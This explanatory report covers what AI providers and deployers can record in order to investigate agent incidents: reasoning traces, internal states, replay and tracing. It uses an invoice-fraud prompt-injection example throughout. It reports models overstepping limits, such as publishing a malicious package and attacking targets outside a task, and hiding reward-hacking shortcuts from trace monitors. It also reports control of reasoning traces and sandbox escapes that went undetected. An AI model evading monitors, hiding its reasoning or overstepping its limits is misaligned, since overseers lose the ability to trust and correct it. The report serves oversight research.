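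The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found the same trend in its own test, where Astra complied on 93% of samples and Sol on 48%. Control weakened over longer stretches of reasoning. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had reported that models were bad at controlling their traces and got worse with more training after the initial phase. Astra's control improved during such training, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it published the card.

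These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often a model shapes its trace without being asked. In one of OpenAI's tests, though, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its trace could make it write less. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. When a task required long written reasoning, a monitor with access to the whole record always found that reasoning. Traces are therefore more dependable for hard problems than for easy decisions.

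### Reasoning that never becomes text

Every language model does some of its reasoning in its internal states. AISI estimates how much a model can do this way by requiring it to answer competition mathematics problems immediately. The result is the time a good student would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. The system card gives 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 for Astra, with a warning that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. In December, AISI put Astra at about 40 minutes and earlier models at no more than about six, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

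Comparing two account numbers is much easier than any of these problems, so the invoice agent could have decided on the payment without writing out any reasoning. The reasoning in its trace may have had little effect on the decision.

Some designs let a model do more of this unwritten work. A "looped" model, or one with recurrent depth, sends its data through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If a 60-layer model runs a block of ten layers four times, each token goes through 90 layer steps instead of 60, and the extra steps produce no text. Kahn (2026), in a Fortune article about safety experts' worries over this technique, reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so providers have a strong commercial reason to use them.

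At least one deployed model, OpenAI's Astra, uses loops. The Information broke the news in early September in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected to the alarm, saying that the company had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details later. In Astra's card, OpenAI also says it is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the model's greater control over its traces. That does not settle how much the loops add to what Astra can do without text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), co-written by Pachocki, found that some architectural changes do improve this ability.

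Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

When a model reasons without writing text, the provider has no text to log, and only the model's internal states could supply the missing reasoning. The provider can at least document whether the model uses loops, and how many, so that an investigator knows how much the trace could be missing. Prefix Sliding, another efficiency technique that Kahn describes, keeps the prompt and the latest few thousand reasoning tokens and discards many of those in between. A provider can preserve the discarded tokens by logging each one as the model writes it.

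### When training rewards a clean trace

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before its tests could fail. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), they report that a monitor with access to the trace caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one given only the actions. The model often stated its plan outright in the trace. The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever its trace revealed an intention to cheat. This stopped some of the cheating, but most of it continued without the model mentioning it in the trace.

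Google later produced a similar result by accident, which Dragan and Popa (2026) use in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the trace. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the trace, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

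If shortcuts really increased by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone judging the run by its traces alone would have seen a marked improvement.

A trace that mentions no shortcut is therefore better evidence of an honest run at some points in a model's training than at others. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that a run involved a shortcut at 50%, then finds no mention of one in the trace. If honest runs never mention shortcuts and a share *s* of real shortcuts go unmentioned, the remaining chance of a shortcut is s / (1 + s). That is 10% for the Google model at the start of training and 27% at the end. For a model that leaves out 75% of influences, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with its hints, it would be 43%, not much below the initial 50%.

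A provider thus has to keep a record of the training beside the traces, linked to the exact model version. It should cover at least:

- any reward or penalty that depended on the trace, including accidental ones, with the dates and the runs affected;
- whether the graders, human or automatic, could see the trace;
- whether the training data included text from other models, which according to OpenAI's November study can increase a model's control over its trace;
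- the results of hint and control tests on that version.

Some of these results will come only after a model's release. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its traces than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet. Providers that keep old model versions can run new tests on them and reassess stored traces.

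Routine inspection of traces could create the same pressure unintentionally. Reading a trace does not itself change a model, but the findings can influence training. A company might choose the candidate version with the fewest alarms, remove flagged sessions from the next training set, or ask raters to judge answers with the trace in view. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using Astra traffic, including training runs. It is fairly confident that Astra's traces were not directly graded to any significant extent, but indirect pressure remains possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, suggests that it could come from training text, which may now contain many accounts of AI companies reading traces.

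This is a good reason to separate the people who inspect traces from the people who set training rewards, but not a good reason to leave the traces unread. If a regulator fined companies for alarming sentences in traces, the easiest response would be to train models not to write them. Companies would have less reason to do this if regulators penalized them for what their systems did and required them to disclose any training on traces.

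### Raw traces and summaries

The summary the wholesaler can request is weaker evidence than the raw trace, because a second model wrote it. "Checked the supplier's details and prepared the payment" would be a fair summary of the invoice trace, but it leaves out the two account endings, the only details the wholesaler needs. If a detail is missing from a summary, the wholesaler can't tell from the summary alone whether the first model left it out of the trace or the second model left it out of the summary.

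*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI study of how competitors copy its models. Smaller models that learned from exact reasoning traces did better at coding and defensive security work than those that learned from summaries, so the exact text evidently contains useful information that the summaries lack. However, the study measured how useful the traces are for training, and an investigator may need different details.

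Summaries may also be missing. When AISI tested Astra through the interface available to customers, up to 80% of the summaries it had planned to use for monitoring were absent in long simulated cybersecurity runs. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's interface also now drops the reasoning that followed an earlier message if a user or agent edits that message. Agents that condense their own message history might trigger this too.

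Raw traces are becoming harder to read. AISI could generally understand Astra's traces, but found them more compressed than those of earlier models and more likely to contain phrases with no clear meaning. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to someone who knew the context, so an outside investigator may need the provider's help to interpret them. A summary is a useful guide to a long trace. If the provider keeps one, it should also store the raw trace and the version of the model that wrote the summary, and treat the raw text as the record.

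### Evidence of intent

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that because current systems reason in human language, people can check their reasoning traces for an intention to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Action logs are weak evidence of intention. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions rarely show whether it was unable or unwilling to do better.

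In one of AISI's tests, Astra worked on simulated cybersecurity tasks where it seemed to have internet access, and it sometimes attacked targets outside the task. It often asked the user for permission first, and in some runs it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of these cases, the raw trace showed that Astra had recognised the reply as automated. Without the trace, an investigator might conclude that it had mistaken the reply for consent.

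Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading traces was one of the only ways to piece together what happened in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Monitors that see only actions are becoming less effective on some tasks. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of the break-out attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

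Sceptics answer that a readable trace makes people feel safer than they should. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should already have less confidence in its monitors, and that some of its evidence for Astra's good behaviour depends on traces that have become less informative. He also doubts that a model must write down its bad intentions to benefit from writing. Notes on the practical details of a plan can be useful even if they never mention its purpose. Pachocki concedes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI can rely on trace monitoring less and less. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the AISI study behind the December figures, finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

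The sceptics' evidence mostly concerns traces that look innocent, and it is convincing about those. It gives much less reason to doubt a trace that contains an admission, because pressure to look good is unlikely to make a model invent one. Admissions still need checking against the activity log. Some of Sol's traces in the coding tests looked suspicious because they described tricks the model tried and then reversed. In another test, a monitor that saw only the trace missed an approval the user gave later in the conversation.

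A stated reason calls for even more caution than a stated fact. In AISI's cybersecurity test, Astra often wrote in its trace that the environment might be simulated, which it was. AISI could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions, and noted that other companies' models had wrongly written the same in real incidents before overstepping their limits. The invoice trace has the same limitation. Its first sentence is good evidence that the model had both account numbers when it paid. The remark that there was no need to confirm may be the reason the model paid or a justification for paying, and only reruns without that sentence can help the wholesaler decide which.

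## Storing a model's internal states or recomputing them

The trace, the e-mail and the tool results are text. While producing its part of that text, the invoice agent's model also computed token probabilities, keys and values, and activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). Saving these internal states would take far more space than saving the text, but a provider can usually recompute them if it has kept the right things.

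### What the numbers can add

Token probabilities show how close a decision was. Without them, the log records that the model began a payment, but not whether the payment had a probability of 73% or 99.9%. At 73%, an unlucky draw is part of the explanation. Probabilities also help distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the software that draws the tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the software from drawing the most likely tokens. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Stored probabilities would have shown that the model had assigned higher probabilities to other tokens.

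With the keys and values, an investigator can restart the run just before the payment, change the next few tokens and see what follows. But the keys and values alone don't show how much weight the model gave to the fraudster's hidden line. That weight also depends on the queries, a third set of numbers that serving software does not normally cache.

Activations hold the most information but are the hardest to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to translate them into text with a pair of models. One model describes an activation in a paragraph, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. Training rewards the pair for making the copy close to the original. The researchers used this method to study why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered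 English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The descriptions also include made-up claims, so the researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them by other means.

Anthropic applied the method to a real incident in 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was working on a cybersecurity exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning trace, the model kept calling the internet simulated. For 44 of the 234 actions where it did so (19%), a translated activation described the environment as real, although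 nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool, which compares activations with the average activation before a given word, found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in these passages, against 8.2% in a matched control.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts. That seems right, because when a genuine payment page has just loaded, the activations will probably carry information about the page whether or not the model has drawn any conclusion from it. The 19% would be easier to interpret alongside a comparable figure for exercises that really are simulated.

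Anthropic learned more by replaying the stored transcript with changes. When it added evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went outside the exercise stayed near 45%. Doubting the simulation, even openly, was evidently not enough to stop the model. This experiment needed the transcript and the model, but no stored internal states.

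*Pando* (2026) compares interpretability tools with simply questioning a model. When the model's explanations were faithful, questioning did at least as well as every tool with internal access. Internal access helped only when a tool isolated the features that mattered to the decision. Internal states are therefore most useful where the trace is empty or unreliable, and even there a provider needs a tool that can interpret them.

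### The size of the record

Two formulas give the storage per token for a model of the usual design:

keys and values = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

activations = layers × width × bytes per number

Attention heads are parallel parts of the attention mechanism, and a model's width is how many numbers each layer passes on for each token. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128, a width of 8,192 and 16-bit numbers needs 327,680 bytes for keys and values and 1,310,720 bytes for activations for each token.

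*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a much smaller cache. Only four of its 40 layers compute their own long-range keys and values. Three of those four merge every two tokens into one entry, and the cache stores most numbers in four bits. It therefore takes up 890 bytes per token, plus a small store for the most recent text. The activations have not shrunk in the same way. The model passes four parallel streams, each 5,120 numbers wide, between its layers, so the activations take up 1.64 MB per token at 16 bits.

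The table gives the cost of storing a session of one million tokens at an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Actual rates vary with the storage provider and the speed of access, and the costs scale in proportion to the rate.

| Record | Per token | One million tokens | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 4 bytes | 4 MB | under $0.0001 |
| Probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens | 120 bytes | 120 MB | $0.002 |
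| Keys and values, 80-layer model | 328 KB | 328 GB | $6.55 |
| Activations, 80-layer model | 1.31 MB | 1.31 TB | $26 |
| Keys and values, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.89 GB | $0.02 |
| Activations, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.64 MB | 1.64 TB | $33 |

A provider could easily afford $26 a month to store the activations from one suspicious session. But if it processed a trillion tokens a day with the 80-layer model, each day's activations would take up 1.3 exabytes and cost $26 million a month to store. Storing the same day's token numbers would cost $80 a month. Saving activations from only a random sample of runs would be cheaper, but the sample would almost certainly miss the invoice run.

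The provider could also save a single layer, which takes 16 KB per token, or 33 cents a month for the whole session. The translators that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built read only one layer. However, the provider would have to choose the layer before knowing which tool an investigator would want to use. Some methods, including the changed transcripts in the Mythos 5 case, would still need the running model. The probabilities of the most likely tokens are an exception, because they are cheap enough to save for every run and they record the values the sampling software actually received.

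Providers already keep some states for days to reuse them. DeepSeek keeps the long-range part of its cache for at least 72 hours. If someone reports a run quickly, a provider with such a cache could preserve that run's entries, but the wholesaler in the invoice case would be weeks too late.

### One pass over the recorded text

In most models, the internal states at each token depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that point. The only random step is sampling the next token, and the record already contains every sampled token. A provider can therefore recompute all the states by running the recorded sequence through the model in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues report that such a pass has three to five times the throughput of generation because the model can process many tokens in parallel.

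Recomputing the activations costs little. An 80-layer model of this width has about 70 billion parameters. A replay takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for a million tokens. Attention adds about 2 × layers × width × tokens², or 1.3 × 10¹⁸. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about an hour. At an assumed $3 an hour, a replay costs less than storing the activations for four days, and the provider pays for it only if somebody investigates.

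Providers make similar choices for commercial reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers the previous generation of DeepSeek's models, describes three ways to handle the largest part of the cache: store all of it, store it at intervals, or store none of it and recompute it when needed.

For a replay, the provider has to keep:

- the token numbers of the complete input and output, including the reasoning, because a model can spell a word with different tokens from those the software would choose when converting the text again;
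- the weights of the exact version in the numerical format it ran in, with the matching token list;
- images and other files in their original form, and the version of the software that prepared them, because the model turns a picture into vectors instead of numbers from the token list;
- tool results exactly as the model received them;
- the versions of the serving software and its settings, the type of processor and the way the model was divided among processors;
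- the sampling settings, including the temperature and the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws.

An auditor needs the sampling settings to generate the same text again or to check how the software sampled it, but not to recompute the model's internal states for a recorded text. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic checks, calls for a registry that fixes the versions of the token list and the software, as well as the rules for choosing tokens.

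Some systems need further log entries because their states don't depend on weights and tokens alone. When part of its cache is missing, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rebuilds it approximately from the last 128 tokens. An exact reconstruction would have to process 128 tokens for every layer. DeepSeek found that the approximation barely affects answer quality, but it makes the states of the text that follows depend on where the cached text ended, so the log should include that position.

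Mixture-of-experts models pose another problem for recomputation. They send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the choice of experts can depend on other customers' requests in the same batch. The provider can hardly store those customers' requests for this purpose, but it can store the choices. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash picks 6 of 384 experts in each of 40 layers, so storing its choices at two bytes each would take 480 bytes per token.

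### Why identical requests give different answers

Generating the same text a second time is harder than recomputing its states, because computers round their results. If results are rounded to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 equals 1000, since 1004 is rounded down each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) equals 1010, since 1008 is rounded up. A model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and its software does not always add them in the same order.

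The order of the arithmetic depends largely on how busy the server is. Providers process several customers' requests together, and the software divides its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), names the varying load as the main reason identical requests give different outputs. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds several other causes, such as dividing a long prompt into chunks or reusing cached keys and values.

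Most of these differences are too small to matter. If rounding moves the probability of the payment from 73.0% to 73.1%, it changes one draw in a thousand. But a long answer contains many draws, and the first different token changes the input for all the later ones. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent the same request to the model Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the software always took the most likely token and made no random draws.

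Karvonen and colleagues replayed recorded texts with the original seed, and over 98% of the tokens matched. If exactly 98% matched and mismatches were independent, a newly generated answer of 100 tokens would be identical to the original 13% of the time, and one of 500 tokens 0.004% of the time. Recomputing the states avoids this divergence because the model continues from the recorded token at every position, even where it would now produce a different one.

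Deterministic inference is meant to remove the differences. Qin and colleagues define it strictly, requiring scores to be identical to the last bit at every output position when the model, configuration, prompt and state of the random generator are the same. They tested vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs with deterministic modes. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM gave identical scores in 177 of 296 comparisons between batches in its default mode, and in all 296 in its deterministic mode. With Gemma 3 4B, the deterministic modes of both programs failed some comparisons of every type.

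Comparing scores from token-by-token generation with scores from a single pass over the same text matters directly for replay. In one configuration of vLLM's special mode, only 5 of 384 such pairs matched for Gemma, so a provider that relies on exact replay should test this case separately.

Vosti, the researchers' own system, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's special mode, but more slowly than both programs' default modes.

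Other estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% more delay on fixed hardware and software, and DeepSeek describes the overhead of its specially written routines as minimal. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of the batches and achieves 15% to 324% more throughput than methods that make every calculation independent of the batch, which means those methods have 13% to 76% less throughput than *CoRun*. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text in the usual fast way, recomputes it in a fixed format before the user sees it, and rolls back if a token differs.

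Most investigations don't require repeating the computation exactly. Rounding differences should rarely change what investigators can learn from an activation, and fifty ordinary reruns are more useful than one exact rerun for learning what an agent tends to do. Exact repetition is more useful when someone suspects that the record is wrong.

### Checking a record against a model

A log may name one model when the provider actually used another, for example a compressed version that is cheaper to run. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues use the seed. Most serving software draws a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the noise, run the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and calculate

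δ = (zₑ + T·gₑ) − (zᵣ + T·gᵣ)

z is a score, g is the noise and T is the temperature. The index e stands for the token the checker expects, and r stands for the token in the record. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero.

In the invoice case, the payment had a score of 2 and the question to the accounts department had a score of 1. If the seed gives noise of 0.3 and 0.9 and the temperature is 1, the totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the checker expects a payment. If the record shows the question instead, δ is the difference between the totals, 0.4. Rounding causes a few small gaps like this in honest records, while a different model causes more and larger ones. The checker therefore averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with runs known to be honest.

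The method distinguished a model compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting eight-bit compression of the cache alone typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and some changes were hard to detect when honest runs came from different types of hardware. An auditor could therefore detect a crude substitution from one short invoice run but would need many runs to detect a subtle one.

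The check can also detect some edits to the input. If a provider removed the hidden line from the stored e-mail, the recorded output would often be a poor match for the edited version. But the provider must commit to the seed before the run. The model had a 27% probability of asking a question instead of making the payment, so a provider that could choose the seed afterwards would need fewer than four attempts on average to find one that produced the question.

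A provider can instead save a fingerprint, a strongly compressed version of some activations, at about 5 to 20 bytes per token. The version in *DiFR* detected four-bit compression of the model from two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the text and the states belong together. Karvonen and colleagues and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) both point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the right model and save valid fingerprints. This is a serious gap in an incident log, because the provider might want to replace the answer rather than the model.

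Cryptographic proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but they are still slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for each pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prepare and another 18 or 19 days to prove. *Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the computation, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its standard configuration always picks the most likely token. It also tolerates some rounding error, and the paper does not prove that errors within that tolerance leave the output tokens unchanged.

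Checking a log by replay requires a trusted copy of the model's weights. Anyone can get one for an open-weight model, but the provider of a closed model has to run the check itself or let an auditor run it under supervision.

### Where replay fails

Replay requires the model's weights. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each and would cost $64 a month to store at the rate assumed above. That is the same space as the activations of 2.4 million tokens on the 80-layer model, so storage costs are a poor reason to delete old weights. Keeping the weights usable as processors and software change is harder, and a thief could steal any archived copy.

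The archive should include versions that were in service for only a few days, such as the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025, and versions that were never released. In August 2026 Anthropic found an incident from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and an archive of released models would not have contained that version. The archive should also include filters, routers and the models that write summaries, since they can cause incidents too. The provider should keep each set of weights at least as long as the logs of the runs that used it.

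A rerun can use the stored tool results until the model departs from the record. If the model then asks for a different supplier's entry, the rerun needs that entry as it stood on the morning of the payment, and it cannot involve the bank at all. Anthropic had another Claude model invent the tool results in its longer reruns, and warns that this may have led to unrepresentative behaviour. A deployer can do better for its own systems by keeping dated copies of the ledger.

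Lost context can mislead an investigator even when the replay runs without errors. In the Mythos 5 incident, the software summarized the model's message history twice. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost none of the answers acknowledged this shortly before the second summary, but about 40% did immediately after it. An investigator who replayed the payment decision from the full history, instead of the summary the model had worked from, might therefore draw the wrong conclusion about it.

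Finally, different parties may hold the weights and the text. In one major incident of 2026, outside investigators had transcripts but could not query the main model. If the wholesaler has a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs, the provider has the weights but the wholesaler has most of the text, with the reasoning encrypted. To replay the invoice run, the wholesaler would have to send its records back to the provider, which would need to have kept the decryption key.

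## Lessons from software tracing and log sampling

In the invoice case, the wholesaler, the provider and the bank each hold part of the record. Engineers of large web services had the same problem inside single companies long before AI agents existed, because one request could pass through thousands of machines that each logged only their own part. They solved it with tracing, which developers of AI agents now use too.

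### One identifier for every step

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how a Google search query goes to many hundreds of servers that each search part of the index, while other systems check the spelling, choose advertisements and look for images or news. If the results arrive late, an engineer can see the total delay but often cannot guess which service caused it. A different team maintains each service, and the set of services may have changed in the past week.

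Google's tracing system, Dapper, gives each request a random 64-bit number, the trace identifier, which each program passes on whenever it calls another. Dapper keeps a timed record of each step, called a span. Each span contains its own identifier and that of its parent, the span that called it. The first span, the root, has no parent. Software can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the whole tree from records that thousands of machines wrote separately. Some earlier systems had no such identifiers and used the timing of messages to infer which ones belonged together. That method needs a lot of data to become accurate, so it would be a poor way to reconstruct a single request, such as a payment.

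Google put the tracing code into a few libraries that nearly all its programs already used. Sigelman and colleagues warn that a tracing system becomes fragile if every developer has to cooperate, because some will forget a step or make a mistake. Agent developers have no such common libraries. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), adding tracing to each new AI framework takes engineers a lot of time, and someone has to maintain the tracing code as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

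### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define the names and meanings of the fields in a span, so that different tools can read the same record. The conventions are unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, which still had no official release on 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). In early December everything in the repository still had the status "Development", and *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) advises developers to expect field names to change. Providers are adopting tracing anyway. In October Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers send traces from its platform to their own monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

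The version from before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, requires only two fields for every model call: the type of operation and the provider. It also requires the requested model and the conversation's identifier if they are available, and the seed if the request includes one. It only recommends recording the model that answered, the temperature and the token counts. The provider's name may be wrong, because the recording software enters a best guess and some services pass requests on to another company's model. OpenTelemetry's list of fields, *Gen AI*, includes a count of reasoning tokens, so a trace can show that a model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning without including any of the text.

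By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the system prompt, the messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls. The project cites the size and sensitivity of this material. Developers who want to record it have to turn on recording themselves.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the trace of a coding assistant, with a root span called "invoke_agent", a "chat" span for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call. The invoice run would have the same structure. The times below are invented.

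| Span | Parent | Start | Duration | Recorded by default | Recorded only if switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent | none | 0.0 s | 41.0 s | Operation, agent's name | System prompt, messages |
| chat 1 | invoke_agent | 1.5 s | 11.0 s | Models, token counts | E-mail with the hidden line |
| execute_tool: ledger | invoke_agent | 13.0 s | 0.6 s | Tool's name, call identifier | Supplier's account, ending 4408 |
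| chat 2 | invoke_agent | 14.0 s | 15.0 s | Models, token counts | Request to pay |
| execute_tool: payment | invoke_agent | 29.5 s | 3.0 s | Tool's name, call identifier | €18,400 to account ending 7731 |
| chat 3 | invoke_agent | 33.0 s | 7.0 s | Models, token counts | Draft with the account number |
| Output filter | invoke_agent | 40.2 s | 0.2 s | Whatever the wholesaler defines | Both versions of the message |

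A developer who wants to know why the run took 41 seconds can see, without any of the text, that the second model call took 15 of them. But the default fields would look much the same for an honest invoice, because in both cases they show that the agent looked something up, made a payment and reported success. Only the last column distinguishes the fraud from ordinary business. The wholesaler also has to design its own span for the filter, since the published list of operations doesn't include filters.

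Holloran recommends recording the whole model call, including automatic retries, as one span, because the user waits for all the attempts. This gives the correct delay but hides the rejected attempts, so an investigator needs a separate span for each one.

### Sampling at the start of a request

Large services usually keep only a fraction of their traces. In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a request whether to record it. Dapper's first production version recorded an average of one request in 1,024, mainly to avoid slowing the service down. In a test on Google's web search, tracing every request increased the average delay by 16.3%, while tracing one in 16 caused an increase within the margin of error.

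Dapper samples a second time when it collects the spans, to limit how much it writes to its database. It converts the trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the span if the number is below a threshold. All the spans in a trace share an identifier, so Dapper keeps or discards each trace whole. In 2010, Google was still producing more than a terabyte of sampled trace data a day.

Speed is a weaker reason to sample traces of AI agents than traces of ordinary software. Creating a span took Dapper about 200 nanoseconds, which hardly matters in a 41-second run. Dapper's spans were also small, averaging 426 bytes, and even the full text of a run takes very little storage compared with the model's internal states.

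For busy services, Sigelman and colleagues found that sampling did not get in the way of most important analyses, because a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. Suppose a faulty update affects 1,200 of an agent's sessions. At a rate of 1 in 1,024, the expected number of recorded sessions is 1,200 / 1,024, or about 1.2. The chance of recording at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹²⁰⁰ = 69%

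Once the fault has affected about 3,070 sessions, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them was recorded. A developer can study any recorded session, since they all have the same fault. The wholesaler, however, needs the record of one particular payment, and at this sampling rate there is a 99.9% chance that the record doesn't exist.

Sampling is also likely to miss part of the record when the harm develops over several sessions. One session might save the fraudster's note in the agent's memory, another might copy the new account into a supplier list, and a third might make the payment. If the software samples each session independently at 10%, it will log all three only once in 1,000 times (0.1³). It will log at least one 27% of the time, but an investigator who finds only the payment won't know where the account number came from. Sampling by a shared identifier would raise the chance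 of logging all three to 10%, but separate sessions normally have separate trace identifiers, and nobody knows beforehand that these three belong together.

### Sampling after the outcome

Tail sampling waits until a run is over before deciding whether to keep its record. The software can then keep every run that ended in an error or took unusually long, and discard most of the rest. This takes more memory, because the software has to hold every run's spans until it decides.

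Tail sampling finds technical failures well, but it would probably have discarded the invoice run, because the run ended normally and the fraud was discovered only weeks later. Head sampling would have relied on even less information. OpenTelemetry recommends making the operation, provider, requested model and server address available at the start for sampling decisions, but none of these fields indicates that the agent is about to pay a stranger.

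A better rule for deployers would be to keep every run that moved money, changed a record, wrote to memory or sent a message outside the company, and to sample the others. This would have kept the invoice run. It would still miss harm that comes from words alone, such as bad medical advice in a conversation without any tool calls.

Random samples are still useful to auditors for estimating how often something happens. If an auditor checks 1,000 random payments and finds none that broke the approval rule, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. In a million payments, that allows up to about 3,000 violations. Dapper's newer sampling scheme stores the sampling probability with each trace so that analysts can estimate the true totals, and an audit log needs the same field. The auditor should also control the selection. If the provider can choose a run's identifier, and the identifier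 determines whether the log includes that run, the provider can exclude runs it doesn't want audited.

OpenTelemetry's conventions allow timing records (spans) and text to be kept under different rules. For production systems with sensitive or bulky data, they recommend storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it on the span. The function that uploads the text should run whether or not the sampling software keeps the span. A deployer could therefore keep only a sample of the spans but all of the text. The upload should then include the run's identifier, because otherwise discarding a span would also discard the only reference to its text.

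### Fields and clocks

Dapper lets developers add their own notes to spans, and in 2010 about 70% of spans had at least one. A Google team that reviewed advertisements relied heavily on these notes but could not search all of them quickly, so it had to write a special program or read traces one by one. The wholesaler would have the same problem if its log contained only sentences like "Invoice 2291 paid to the new account". If the log had separate fields for the account paid and the account in the ledger, a single query would find every other payment in which the two differ.

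Fields with the same name can still mean different things. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text from the cache, while Anthropic's main count leaves it out and reports it separately. For a request of 100,000 tokens with 95,000 from the cache, OpenAI's field would contain 100,000 and Anthropic's would contain 5,000. Under OpenTelemetry's convention, the field should hold the total, so the recording software has to add Anthropic's numbers together. An investigator who opens a log years later needs to know which version of the conventions it follows, and ideally has the provider's original response.

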